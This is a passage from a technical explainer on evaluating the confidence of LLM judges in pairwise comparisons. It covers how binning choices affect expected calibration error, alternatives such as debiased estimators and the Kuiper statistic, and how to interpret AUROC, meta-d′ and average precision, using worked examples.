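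The edges of the bins matter too. If a judge votes ten times, every possible majority share lies exactly on the edge of a bin of width 0.1. Suppose that 100 verdicts have confidence 0.9, another 100 have confidence 1.0, and 95% of each group are right. If each bin includes its lower edge, the two groups share the top bin, where mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, and the ECE is zero. If each bin includes its upper edge, the groups are in different bins and the ECE is 0.05. (With this second rule, a confidence of exactly 0.5 also ends up in a sixth bin, the one from 0.4 to 0.5.)

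### Simulations and theory on the best number of bins

On real data, nobody knows a model's true accuracy at each confidence value, so an ECE can't be checked against the true calibration error. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, used simulations to get around this. They took the outputs of ten image classifiers and fitted one curve to the distribution of confidences and another to accuracy as a function of confidence. By treating these curves as the truth, they could calculate the true calibration error, generate 1,000 artificial test sets of any given size, and measure how far the binned estimates were from the true error on average.

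In one study, equal-mass bins had less bias than equal-width bins for all three binned estimators tested. The classifiers were usually very confident, so equal-width bins put most predictions in the top bin and few in the others. The number of bins that gave the least bias grew with the size of the test set, and using too many or too few could make the estimated ECE too high or too low.

The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, which is consistent with the chance formula. Even with 5,000 examples, the standard estimate for such a model could be 2 percentage points too high. With 200 examples, an estimate of 12% could correspond to a true error of either 5% or 8%, depending on how the confidences were distributed. Roelofs and colleagues also found that detecting a true error of 2% took more than 10,000 examples, and that with fewer than 500, only errors above 10% could be detected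 reliably.

These figures don't transfer exactly to a judge's ECE, because the simulations used the square root of the average squared gap, which gives large gaps more weight. On the ten pairs with bins of width 0.1, this version is 0.312, while ordinary ECE is 0.291. A judge's confidences may also be distributed differently from an image classifier's. But the chance formula also implies the main problem, that a few hundred examples can't distinguish good calibration from mediocre calibration.

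Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derived a limit on the combined error. For B equal-width bins and n test examples, the average distance between the binned ECE and the true calibration error is at most

(1 + L)/B + √(2B ln 2 / n),

where L is a limit on how steeply accuracy can change with confidence. The first term is the error from wide bins, which shrinks as B grows. The second is the error from a finite sample, which grows with B. Setting the derivative with respect to B to zero gives

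(1 + L)/B² = ½ √(2 ln 2 / (nB)),

so B^(3/2) is proportional to √n, and the best number of bins is proportional to the cube root of n. They found the same rate for equal-mass bins. With eight times as many pairs, a researcher should use twice as many bins, and the limit on the error falls by half. Going from 350 pairs to 2,000 justifies about 1.8 times as many bins.

This result is more useful for deciding how the number of bins should grow with the number of pairs than for choosing a specific number, because L is unknown and the formula describes a worst case. If L is 1 and there are 2,000 pairs, the limit is lowest at about 28 bins, where it is still 0.21, much larger than the differences researchers usually want to measure. The proof also assumes that confidence varies continuously, which is false for vote shares and for most verbalized confidence.

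### Verbalized confidence uses only a few values

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to answer questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The questions came from three datasets covering general knowledge, arithmetic and common misconceptions. The models used between 15 and 28 of the 101 available values, and each model's three most frequent ratings accounted for 78.2% to 92.1% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated its confidence at 100 for 68.4% of its answers, but only 79% of those answers were right. GPT-5.2's most frequent rating was 95, which it gave for 42.1% of its answers.

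With ratings like these, most equal-width bins are empty or nearly so, and the ECE depends mainly on one or two bins. On the general-knowledge questions, Dai and Wang computed ECE for two models with ten bins of each type:

| Model and scale | Equal width | Equal mass | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, 0 to 100 | 0.082 | 0.051 | 0.031 |
| GPT-5.2, 0 to 20 | 0.054 | 0.048 | 0.006 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, 0 to 100 | 0.115 | 0.078 | 0.037 |
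| Llama 4 Maverick, 0 to 20 | 0.082 | 0.075 | 0.007 |

On the 0 to 100 scale, the choice of bin type changed ECE by about a third. Increasing the number of equal-width bins from ten to twenty raised GPT-5.2's ECE from 0.082 to 0.102. Asking for a rating from 0 to 20 reduced the difference between bin types to less than 0.01. These models were answering questions, not comparing responses, but a judge asked for a number could also default to 90 or 95.

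Equal-mass bins can also raise ECE. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026), switching from fifteen equal-width bins to equal-mass bins raised the median ECE of Claude Fable 5.1 from 0.073 to 0.123 and that of Claude Sonnet 5 from 0.075 to 0.156. The ECE of JEV, whose confidences are nearly continuous, barely changed (0.157 to 0.154). Sonnet 5's ECE was therefore about half of JEV's with equal-width bins, but nearly the same with equal-mass bins.

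The treatment of equal confidences may explain the opposite results. Suppose 100 verdicts all have confidence 0.9, and 90 are right. They are perfectly calibrated, and a single bin gives an ECE of zero. If software splits them at random into ten bins of ten, chance differences between the bins produce an ECE of about 0.07. If it splits them in file order and the file lists the correct verdicts first, nine bins are entirely right and one is entirely wrong, so the ECE is 0.18. Software that keeps equal confidences together avoids this problem, but it produces fewer bins than the user asked for, which tends to lower ECE.

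For a signal with only a few values, the simplest solution is to give each value its own bin. Every verdict in a bin then has the same confidence, so overconfidence at one value can't cancel underconfidence at another, and only the error from chance remains. Rare values still need to be pooled with their neighbors, and a paper should explain how it pooled them.

### When the choice of bins changes the conclusion

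Large differences in ECE usually remain when the bins change. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) compares a classification model's original confidences on 1,065 items with those corrected by temperature scaling and by isotonic regression. Temperature scaling divides the model's logits by a constant, while isotonic regression fits a rising step function to accuracy. With four different numbers of equal-width bins and one set of equal-mass bins, ECE was 0.133 to 0.156 for the original confidences, 0.096 to 0.116 for isotonic regression, and 0.065 to 0.091 for temperature scaling. The order of the three was always the same, but the difference between temperature scaling and isotonic regression was 0.035 with ten equal-width bins and 0.014 with ten equal-mass bins.

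Small differences in ECE are less dependable. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares signals on the same 842 questions. With ten bins, verbalized confidence and a probe of the model's internal activations had nearly the same ECE, 0.033 and 0.034. With fifteen bins, the scores were 0.037 and 0.050, so verbalized confidence seemed clearly better. The models answered 28% of the questions correctly. At that accuracy, 842 perfectly calibrated confidences spread evenly over the bins would have an ECE of about 0.039 with ten bins and 0.048 with fifteen. The probe's scores are close to these figures, so its higher ECE with fifteen bins may be due to chance alone.

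The choice of bins can also affect which correction method looks best. Roelofs and colleagues compared the calibration error of three correction methods on each of ten image classifiers. The method with the lowest standard ECE, computed with fifteen equal-width bins, also had the lowest error by their best estimate of the true error for only three of the ten classifiers.

### Weighted and unweighted averages

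ECE weights each bin by the number of verdicts it holds. Some researchers give every bin the same weight instead, which can change the result a lot if most verdicts are in one or two bins.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, compared asking the judge for P(A) directly with reading it from the token probabilities, using 490 pairs. For each method, Landesberg sorted the probabilities into five bins, measured the gap between the mean P(A) in each bin and how often A was preferred, and took an unweighted average of the gaps.

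| Range of P(A) | Stated: mean P(A) | A preferred | Error | Token: mean P(A) | A preferred | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 to 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.12 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
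| **Unweighted mean** | | | **0.12** | | | **0.27** |

Landesberg notes that most of the token probabilities were below 0.2 or above 0.8. The three middle bins therefore hold a minority of the pairs but have three fifths of the weight in the average. They are also noisy. If one held only ten pairs, chance alone would produce an error of about 0.13 for a perfectly calibrated judge with P(A) near 0.5.

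Ordinary ECE would give more weight to the two end bins, where the errors are 0.29 and 0.37, so the score for token probabilities would probably be above 0.3. The stated probabilities could score from 0.05 to 0.23, depending on how the pairs divide among the bins. They would very likely still score better, but the ratio between the two methods' scores could be quite different from the ratio between their unweighted averages.

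In the end bin where token probabilities favored B, mean confidence in B was 0.97, but people preferred B only 69% of the time. In the opposite end bin, mean confidence in A was 0.98, but people preferred A only 61% of the time. The judge was overconfident in both directions, so the errors for A and B verdicts would not cancel here if Landesberg had scored confidence in the verdict instead of P(A).

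### Alternatives to fixed bins

Several methods reduce the dependence on bins, although each brings an assumption or a setting of its own.

**The monotone sweep**, which Roelofs and colleagues proposed, chooses the number of equal-mass bins automatically. It starts with two bins and adds one at a time, stopping before accuracy would fall from any bin to the next higher one. On the ten pairs, two bins have accuracies of 0.6 and 0.8. Three bins, with the extra pair in the top one, have 0.67, 0.67 and 0.75. With four, accuracy falls from 1.0 to 0.67 in the top bin, so the sweep uses three, and the ECE is 0.127. If the extra pair goes in the bottom bin instead, accuracy falls between two of the three bins, so the sweep uses two, and the ECE is 0.093. The placement of an extra pair matters much less in a large sample.

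In the simulations based on real classifiers, the sweep had the lowest bias overall and picked the right correction method in seven of ten cases. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses it for all its calibration measurements of language models. The method assumes that higher confidence never means lower true accuracy. Roelofs and colleagues justify this for classifiers trained to maximize the likelihood of the correct label, but few language models were trained that way to predict human preferences. If a judge is most confident when it prefers a polished but wrong response, the sweep will stop adding bins early and average over the region where the judge is overconfident.

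**Debiased estimators** remove the part of the error that chance is expected to add. They are easiest to understand with squared gaps. Let u be 1 − c for a correct verdict and −c for a wrong one. The squared gap in a bin is the square of the average u, which expands into the squares of the individual u's and the products of u's from different verdicts. The squares are positive even if the judge is perfectly calibrated, while the products average out to zero. The estimator in Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*, therefore keeps only the products:

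T = (1/N) Σ (1/(n_m − 1)) Σ u_i u_j.

The outer sum runs over bins with at least two verdicts, and the inner sum over all ordered pairs of different verdicts i and j in the bin. For the ten pairs, with bins of width 0.1, the ordinary average squared gap is 0.097 and T is −0.009. A true squared error can't be negative, so the best estimate is zero. This agrees with the earlier calculation, which showed that chance could account for most of the 0.291.

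Debiasing corrects the bias from small samples but not from wide bins, so the user still has to choose the bins. In the simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, the debiased estimator did better than the sweep for perfectly calibrated models and worse for realistic ones, particularly in small samples.

**Smoothed estimators** replace bins with a weighted average in which verdicts with similar confidences count most. This removes the bin edges, but the user has to choose a bandwidth, which sets how similar the confidences must be and has much the same effect as bin width. An early version based on kernel density estimation had the lowest bias of any method in those simulations for perfectly calibrated models, but by far the highest for realistic ones. A newer version, SmoothECE, can set the bandwidth automatically. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) reports SmoothECE alongside equal-width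 and equal-mass ECE, and selects the bandwidth again for each resampled dataset, so the error bars include the uncertainty from this choice.

**Confidence intervals** show how much an ECE estimate could vary, which a single score doesn't. Many researchers use the bootstrap, resampling the test set with replacement and recomputing ECE each time. But ECE can't go below zero, and resampling adds noise to a score that chance has already inflated. In simulations with 100 examples, Sun and colleagues found that for models with little miscalibration, bootstrap intervals contained the true error much less often than they should. They derived intervals from the distribution of T instead. For a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease, the bootstrap interval was 2.97% to 11.30%, which suggests miscalibration, while theirs was 0% to 8.27%.

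They also tested four language models that stated their confidence on 100 business ethics questions. The usual ECE with 20 bins was 37.3%, 13.9%, 9.0% and 7.2%. Only the first model was significantly miscalibrated, but the other three may also be miscalibrated, since 100 questions are too few to detect moderate errors. The method also assumes that confidences are spread across the whole range, which is doubtful for verbalized scores. It assumes that the examples are independent too, so for pairs that share prompts, the interval should account for the grouping, as Landesberg did for his main results by resampling whole prompts.

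**The Kuiper statistic** needs no bins. It uses a running total of u, starting from zero, over the verdicts sorted from lowest to highest confidence. The statistic is the highest value of the total minus the lowest, divided by the number of verdicts. For the ten pairs, the total is highest after pair 8, at 0.17, and lowest after pair 3, at −1.00, so the statistic is 1.17/10 = 0.117. The five verdicts between those points have confidences from 0.74 to 0.92, which add up to 4.17, but only three of the verdicts are right, a difference of 1.17. The statistic is therefore the largest net error over any stretch of confidence, as a share of all verdicts.

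Radharapu and colleagues used the Kuiper statistic as their main measure of judge calibration because they considered it more stable than ECE. Their version multiplies each u by the verdict's confidence, so errors at high confidence count more. This weighting lowers the result for the ten pairs to 0.099. The two measures sometimes led to different conclusions. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama judge on JudgeBench, a set of pairs with one correct and one incorrect response, verbalized confidence had a far worse Kuiper statistic than the share of ten samples that agreed with the verdict (0.205 against 0.077), but their ECEs were nearly equal (0.188 and 0.193). For another judge, GPT-OSS-20B, the probe had a better Kuiper statistic than sample agreement on correctness questions (0.069 against 0.093) but a worse ECE (0.119 against 0.098).

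This is partly due to the extra weight on high confidence and partly because errors in the running total can cancel when overconfident and underconfident stretches alternate. ECE prevents this cancellation when the stretches are in different bins. Chance also affects the Kuiper statistic, because the running total for a perfectly calibrated judge behaves like a random walk. The expected value of the unweighted statistic for such a judge is about the same as the chance ECE with four equally filled bins. At an accuracy of 0.8, that is 0.014 for 2,000 pairs and 0.034 for 350. Equal confidences can affect the statistic too, because the order in which they enter the total can change its highest and lowest points. Updating the total only after each group of equal confidences avoids this.

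### What a paper needs to report

To reproduce an ECE value, a reader needs to know more than the number of bins. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026), for example, specifies that its ten bins have equal width and include their upper edges, and that empty bins are skipped. It measures accuracy on all answers but calibration only on those with a valid confidence between 0 and 1. It computes each score separately for each dataset, then averages across datasets with equal weight.

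The choice between averaging ECE across datasets and pooling their pairs first has a large effect when the datasets are small. Suppose there are 2,000 pairs, split into ten datasets of 200. With five equally filled bins and an accuracy of 0.8, a perfectly calibrated judge has an expected ECE of about 0.05 on each dataset, and averaging the ten scores doesn't reduce it. Pooling the pairs first lowers it to 0.016, but lets overconfidence on one dataset cancel underconfidence on another.

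A reproducible ECE for a pairwise judge therefore needs the following information:

- whether the score uses the confidence of the verdict or P(A), and what range that number can take;
- the number and type of bins, where they start and end, and which edge each one includes;
- how the software handles equal confidences, if the bins are equal-mass;
- whether the average weights bins by their size, and whether it uses absolute or squared gaps;
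- the number of pairs, and how many the researchers dropped because the judge gave no valid confidence;
- whether they pooled datasets or averaged their scores;
- how they calculated any confidence interval, including whether they resampled pairs or whole prompts.

Researchers can also publish each verdict's confidence, whether it was correct, and an identifier for its prompt. Readers can then recompute ECE with any bins and check how much of it would arise by chance.

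## AUROC: does confidence rank correct verdicts above wrong ones?

AUROC needs no bins. It uses only the order of the confidences and measures how often a correct verdict ranks above a wrong one.

### An area and a probability

Suppose a user accepts every verdict with confidence at or above a threshold, then lowers the threshold step by step. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of all correct verdicts accepted at each threshold (the true positive rate) against the share of all wrong verdicts accepted (the false positive rate). AUROC is the area under this curve.

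The other definition has no curve. Pick one correct verdict and one wrong verdict at random. AUROC is the probability that the correct one has the higher confidence, with equal confidences counting half. With n₊ correct and n₋ wrong verdicts, this is

AUROC = (1 / (n₊n₋)) Σ Σ [1 if c_i > c_j, ½ if c_i = c_j, 0 if c_i < c_j],

where i runs over the correct verdicts and j over the wrong ones. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) uses this form to score how well a model's confidence shows which questions it should decline to answer.

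Tracing the curve as the threshold falls shows why the two definitions agree. Each correct verdict accepted moves the curve up by 1/n₊, and each wrong one moves it right by 1/n₋, adding a rectangle of that width to the area. The rectangle's height is the share of correct verdicts already accepted because their confidence is higher than the wrong verdict's. The total area is therefore the average, over all wrong verdicts, of the share of correct verdicts ranked above each one.

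The ten pairs have seven correct and three wrong verdicts, so there are 21 comparisons.

| Wrong verdict | Confidence | Correct verdicts ranked above it | Area added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 3 | 0.92 | 2 of 7 | 0.095 |
| Pair 7 | 0.74 | 5 of 7 | 0.238 |
| Pair 10 | 0.55 | 7 of 7 | 0.333 |
| **Total** | | **14 of 21** | **0.667** |

An AUROC of 1 means every correct verdict ranks above every wrong one, and random confidences give 0.5 on average. Below 0.5, the judge tends to be more confident when it is wrong. Reversing the confidence ranking would turn an AUROC of 0.4 into 0.6, but a user needs labeled pairs to find out that the ranking should be reversed.

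### AUROC for correctness and AUROC for response A

Researchers can also compute an AUROC for P(A), which measures whether P(A) is higher on pairs where people preferred A than on pairs where they preferred B. Psychologists make the same distinction between a type 1 AUROC, which measures how well responses distinguish two states of the world, and a type 2 AUROC, which measures how well confidence distinguishes correct responses from incorrect ones (*The future of metacognition research*). The positive class can also depend on which model wrote the preferred response. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) calculates judges' sensitivity and specificity, the two rates used to plot an ROC curve, and counts a pair as positive if people preferred Alpaca-13B's response.

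The two AUROCs can differ widely. The 200 pairs that showed how errors for A and B cancel all have confidence 0.8, so the AUROC for correctness is 0.5. But P(A) is 0.8 on half of them and 0.2 on the other half, and people prefer A much more often when it is 0.8, so the AUROC for A is 0.81.

For a judge without position bias, a simple formula connects the two. Suppose confidence is always above 0.5, the judge's accuracy is a, and the test set contains every pair in both orders. Compare a random row where people prefer A with a random row where they prefer B:

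- If both verdicts are right, which has probability a², P(A) is above one half in the first row and below it in the second, so the order is correct.
- If both are wrong, the order is reversed.
- If one is right and the other wrong, the order is correct only when the right verdict has the higher confidence.

Therefore

AUROC for A = a² + 2a(1 − a) × AUROC for correctness.

For the ten pairs this gives 0.49 + 0.42 × 0.667 = 0.77. If confidence carries no information, the AUROC for correctness is 0.5 and the right-hand side simplifies to a. A judge that is right 80% of the time can therefore have an AUROC for A of 0.80 even though its confidence is useless for deciding which verdicts to trust. Only the AUROC for correctness measures how useful confidence is for selective evaluation.

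The AUROC for A is also undefined if the preferred response is always listed first, because then people never preferred B. This can easily happen with datasets such as RewardBench, which store each pair as a chosen and a rejected response. The AUROC for correctness may still exist, but a judge biased toward the first position would look more accurate than it is. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) avoids both problems by including each pair in both orders, which turns 1,000 RewardBench pairs into 2,000 rows.

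### Rescaling the confidence changes nothing

Applying a strictly increasing function to every confidence keeps them in the same order, so it can't change AUROC. Temperature scaling is one example. Dividing the difference between the two logits by 7.4 turns a confidence of 0.99 into 0.65. If 0.65 was the right figure, this removes an error of 34 percentage points without changing AUROC.

A judge can have a perfect AUROC and still have a large calibration error. The judge described earlier is right on 70% of pairs and reports confidence 0.99 on every correct verdict and 0.98 on every wrong one. Its AUROC is 1, and its ECE is 0.29.

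The size of the gap in confidence between right and wrong verdicts therefore doesn't affect AUROC, although researchers sometimes treat a small gap as a sign of poor discrimination. In *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation*, Woo, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to choose between two of their own solutions and state their confidence. Over 17,420 choices, mean confidence was only 0.005 higher for correct choices than for incorrect ones. But a gap of 0.01 was enough for perfect discrimination in the example above. Two other findings are stronger evidence that the confidence was uninformative. The gap was negative in 21 of 52 model-dataset combinations, and 38% of choices with a confidence of at least 0.9 were wrong, even when all three reference judges agreed.

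Unlike the other common corrections, isotonic regression can change AUROC, because it can give the same value to verdicts that had different confidences. Fitted to the ten pairs, it assigns 1 to pairs 1 and 2, 0.75 to pairs 3 to 6, 0.667 to pairs 7 to 9, and 0 to pair 10. AUROC rises from 0.667 to 0.786 and ECE falls to zero. Both improvements are misleading, because the regression was fitted to the same labels used to score it. On new pairs, AUROC could rise or fall.

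### When a good ranking is enough

Badshah and colleagues tested two ways to set a confidence threshold for Llama-3.1-70B on MT-Bench, aiming for at most 10% errors among accepted verdicts. The first took the model's predictive probabilities at face value and accepted every verdict above 0.90. This covered 80.9% of pairs, but 18.4% of the accepted verdicts were wrong. The second tuned the threshold on 1,000 labeled pairs, which reduced coverage to 39.6% and errors to 10.2%. Both used the same confidences, which had an AUROC of 0.741.

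Fitting a threshold can take fewer labels. Their own method, SCOPE, uses bidirectional preference entropy as the signal and adds a small safety margin when it sets the threshold. For the same judge and dataset, it covered 36% of pairs when fitted on 50 labeled pairs, 50% with 200, and 55% with 1,000, and the average error rate stayed below 10% each time. The labeled pairs have to resemble the ones the judge will see later. A threshold fitted on RewardBench, where this judge is more accurate, gave an 18.9% error rate on MT-Bench.

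A user needs calibration as well as a good ranking to set a threshold without labels, to estimate from the confidences alone how many accepted verdicts are wrong, or to combine the probabilities of several judges.

Misranked verdicts also make a threshold harder to fit. Jung and colleagues' procedure lowers the threshold step by step, so a cluster of confident errors near the top, like pair 3 in the example, can stop the search early even if most verdicts just below are right. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (Jin, Tao and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a small neural network to rank verdicts directly. The network's loss is based on the share of comparisons between a correct and a wrong verdict in which the wrong one gets higher confidence. This share equals one minus AUROC if no confidences are equal.

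With Mistral-7B as the judge on AlpacaEval, the network raised AUROC from 0.582 for Simulated Annotators to 0.667. In a cascade from Mistral-7B to Llama3-70B to GPT-OSS-120B with a target of 85% agreement, the share of random data splits that met the target rose from 72.8% to 82.1%, with slightly higher coverage. That is still below the 90% the procedure is designed to reach. The method also requires a lot of data and computation. It needs about 3,000 training examples per dataset, and its inputs are the judge's probabilities under every subset of each annotator's example decisions. With five annotators and five examples each, this takes 155 judge runs per pair.

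### Equal confidences

When a correct and a wrong verdict have the same confidence, the pair gets half credit, as if their order were chosen at random. On the ROC curve, verdicts with equal confidence are added at the same time, which produces a diagonal line instead of separate steps up and to the right. *Refining Uniform Discrimination Metrics*, which applies AUROC to models of where species live, explains that the area under these diagonals matches the half-credit count, so the two definitions of AUROC still agree.

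Suppose the judge in the ten-pair example reports only one decimal place, rounded down. Pairs 1, 2 and 3 then all have confidence 0.9, and pairs 6 and 7 both have 0.7. The verdict on pair 3 is wrong, so the correct verdicts on pairs 1 and 2, which used to rank above it, now score only half a point each against it. The correct verdict on pair 6 also scores half a point against the wrong one on pair 7. The total falls from 14 to 12.5, and AUROC falls from 0.667 to 0.595.

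If code sorts verdicts by confidence without treating equal confidences specially, the AUROC depends on the order of the verdicts in the file. In this example, it is 0.667 if correct verdicts come first within each group of equal confidences, and 0.524 if wrong ones do. For a judge that always reports the same confidence, it could be anything from 0 to 1, instead of the correct 0.5. *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values* tested ten packages and found that one, PerfMeas, orders equal scores by their position in the input when it draws precision-recall curves. Most of the ten gave identical AUROC values, so the risk is probably greater in code that researchers write themselves.

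Having few distinct values also limits the choice of threshold. With five votes, a user can accept every verdict, those with at least four votes, or only the unanimous ones. Suppose 20% of pairs have unanimous votes and 95% of those verdicts are right, while another 30% have four votes and 85% are right. Together the two groups are right 89% of the time, so a user who wants 90% of accepted verdicts to be right can accept only the unanimous ones, and coverage stays at 20%. Adding a random half of the four-vote group would meet the target with 35% coverage, and a finer signal could do better by picking out the more reliable half.

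Badshah and colleagues saw something similar when they tested Jung and colleagues' acceptance procedure with vote shares from five simulated annotators. On MT-Bench with a 10% error target, the procedure's coverage was 17% to 23% for all four judges. They attribute this low coverage to the vote share having only three possible values, so the procedure can in effect accept only unanimous verdicts. SCOPE's coverage was 50% to 54% with the three larger judges, but only 25% with the smallest, Qwen2.5-7B.

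The two methods differ in more than their use of vote shares. SCOPE also uses a less conservative test, and its signal ranks verdicts better. With Qwen2.5-14B, the AUROC was 0.777 for bidirectional preference entropy and 0.600 for the simulated annotators' votes. The original version of Simulated Annotators, which averages probabilities, may not have the same low coverage.

The same researchers also tested self-consistency, which samples five verdicts and uses the majority's share as the confidence, with two judges on three datasets. On MT-Bench and RewardBench, the majority verdicts were 3.5 to 10.5 points more accurate than those from bidirectional preference entropy. But AUROC was at or below 0.5 in five of the six combinations of judge and dataset, and 0.501 in the sixth. The lowest was 0.413, for Qwen2.5-7B on MT-Bench. With 2,000 pairs, this is too far below 0.5 to be chance, so unanimous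 verdicts there must have tended to be less reliable than split ones.

Badshah and colleagues link this failure to the small number of distinct values, but coarse values alone would pull AUROC toward 0.5, not below it. In their own results, Swap-and-Aggregate, which checks only whether the judge picks the same response in both orders, has even fewer values, yet its AUROC on the same datasets was between 0.66 and 0.77. Position bias is a possible cause, because a judge that strongly favors the first position can be unanimous and wrong if the responses appear in the same order in all five samples. However, position bias wouldn't explain the large gain in accuracy, and the AUROC result needs replication before anyone concludes that repeated votes are useless as confidence.

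### Why AUROCs of different judges are hard to compare

Each judge's AUROC depends on its own errors, so a more accurate judge can have a lower AUROC. Suppose a second judge gives the same ten confidences but gets pair 10 right. It has eight correct verdicts and two wrong ones, and the correct verdict ranks higher in only 7 of 16 comparisons. AUROC falls from 0.667 to 0.438 because the second judge avoids the error that had the lowest confidence. If it had got pair 3 right instead, AUROC would have risen to 0.875.

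Comparing two confidence signals on the same verdicts avoids this problem, as it does for ECE. To compare judges, some researchers use meta-d′, a correction from psychology. It comes from signal detection theory, which models a choice between two options as a reading of noisy evidence. On each pair, the evidence is a number drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of d′/2 if A is better or −d′/2 if B is better. The judge picks A if the number is positive, so its accuracy is Φ(d′/2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The ideal confidence depends only on how far the number is from zero.

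In this model, accuracy limits how well confidence can separate right from wrong verdicts. *How to measure metacognition* gives the extreme case of a person who performs at chance, whose correct answers are flukes that nothing could distinguish from errors. For higher accuracies, the AUROC for A is Φ(d′/√2), and the earlier formula converts it into the AUROC for correctness. An ideal judge's AUROC for correctness would be 0.67 at 70% accuracy, 0.76 at 80% and 0.86 at 90%.

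Meta-d′ is the d′ at which an ideal judge would produce the observed ROC curve for correctness. The M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by the judge's actual d′, and it equals 1 if the confidence uses all the available information. For example, a judge with 80% accuracy has a d′ of 1.68. If its AUROC is 0.67, which is what an ideal judge would have at 70% accuracy, its meta-d′ is about 1.05 and its M-ratio is about 0.62.

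*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) recommends meta-d′ for AI systems whenever possible because AUROC varies with accuracy. It acknowledges recent evidence that the M-ratio isn't fully independent of accuracy either. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) dropped the M-ratio for factual questions after finding that differences in it reflected violations of its underlying assumptions. It instead measures the share of uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes. The least accurate model had the most informative confidence by this measure.

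Pairwise judging suits meta-d′ better than open-ended questions do, since there are exactly two options, but the meta-d′ model wrongly assumes that all pairs are equally difficult. Suppose a judge is always right on an easy half of the pairs, guesses on the other half, and has higher confidence on the easy ones. Its accuracy is 75% and its AUROC is 0.83, while an ideal judge under the meta-d′ model would score only 0.71 at that accuracy. The M-ratio would be about 1.7, as if the judge used more information than it had. Real judges can also exceed the model's limit. Qwen2.5-14B had an AUROC of 0.777 at 76.6% accuracy, where the limit is 0.73.

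Papers also differ in what they call d′. Dai and Wang calculate both d′ and meta-d′ from confidence, using different cutoffs, so the ratio of the two doesn't correct for accuracy in the usual way. In their main comparison, this ratio ranked the six models in the same order as AUROC. For judges, reporting accuracy next to AUROC is simpler and requires fewer assumptions.

### Sampling error

The precision of an AUROC depends on the numbers of correct and wrong verdicts, not only on their total. A standard formula from Hanley and McNeil (1982) gives the variance as

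[θ(1 − θ) + (n₊ − 1)(Q₁ − θ²) + (n₋ − 1)(Q₂ − θ²)] / (n₊n₋),

where θ is the AUROC, Q₁ = θ/(2 − θ) and Q₂ = 2θ²/(1 + θ). Q₁ approximates the probability that two random correct verdicts both rank above the same wrong one, and Q₂ the probability that one correct verdict ranks above two wrong ones. The table shows the standard error for an AUROC of 0.70.

| Pairs | Accuracy | Wrong verdicts | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
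|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.77 | 460 | 0.013 | 0.675 to 0.725 |
| 2,000 | 0.95 | 100 | 0.023 | 0.655 to 0.745 |
| 350 | 0.60 | 140 | 0.028 | 0.646 to 0.754 |

The AUROC of a very accurate judge is hard to estimate because the judge makes few errors. For the ten pairs, the standard error is about 0.19, so an AUROC of 0.667 is compatible with anything from no discrimination to nearly perfect discrimination.

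The formula assumes independent verdicts, which is wrong for a test set that contains each pair in both orders. If the judge treats the two copies identically, 2,000 rows contain only as much information as 1,000 pairs. At 77% accuracy, the true standard error is then 0.018, not 0.013. A bootstrap that draws rows separately also wrongly assumes they are independent. Drawing whole pairs, with both copies kept together, corrects this. Zhu and colleagues likewise keep both copies of a pair in the same part when they split their data. Otherwise, a threshold fitted on one copy would be tested on the other and could look more reliable than it is.

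## AUPRC: how accurate are the verdicts that would be accepted?

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) depends on both the judge's accuracy and how well its confidence ranks correct verdicts above incorrect ones. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it doesn't measure how many of the accepted verdicts are right. A judge with 60% accuracy and one with 95% accuracy can have the same AUROC, although a user who accepts half of each judge's verdicts will get far more errors from the first.

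Correct verdicts are usually the positive class in the precision-recall curve. At a given confidence threshold, precision is the share of accepted verdicts that are correct, and recall is the share of all correct verdicts that the user accepts. Lowering the threshold never reduces recall, but it can raise or lower precision.

### Average precision on the ten pairs

This table accepts the ten pairs one at a time, starting with the most confident verdict.

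| Pair added | Verdict | Coverage | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 0.10 | 0.143 | 1.000 |
| 2 | Right | 0.20 | 0.286 | 1.000 |
| 3 | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.286 | 0.667 |
| 4 | Right | 0.40 | 0.429 | 0.750 |
| 5 | Right | 0.50 | 0.571 | 0.800 |
| 6 | Right | 0.60 | 0.714 | 0.833 |
| 7 | Wrong | 0.70 | 0.714 | 0.714 |
| 8 | Right | 0.80 | 0.857 | 0.750 |
| 9 | Right | 0.90 | 1.000 | 0.778 |
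| 10 | Wrong | 1.00 | 1.000 | 0.700 |

The most common estimate of the area is average precision. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) defines it as a sum of precisions, each weighted by the increase in recall since the previous threshold:

AP = Σ (R_k − R_{k−1}) · P_k,

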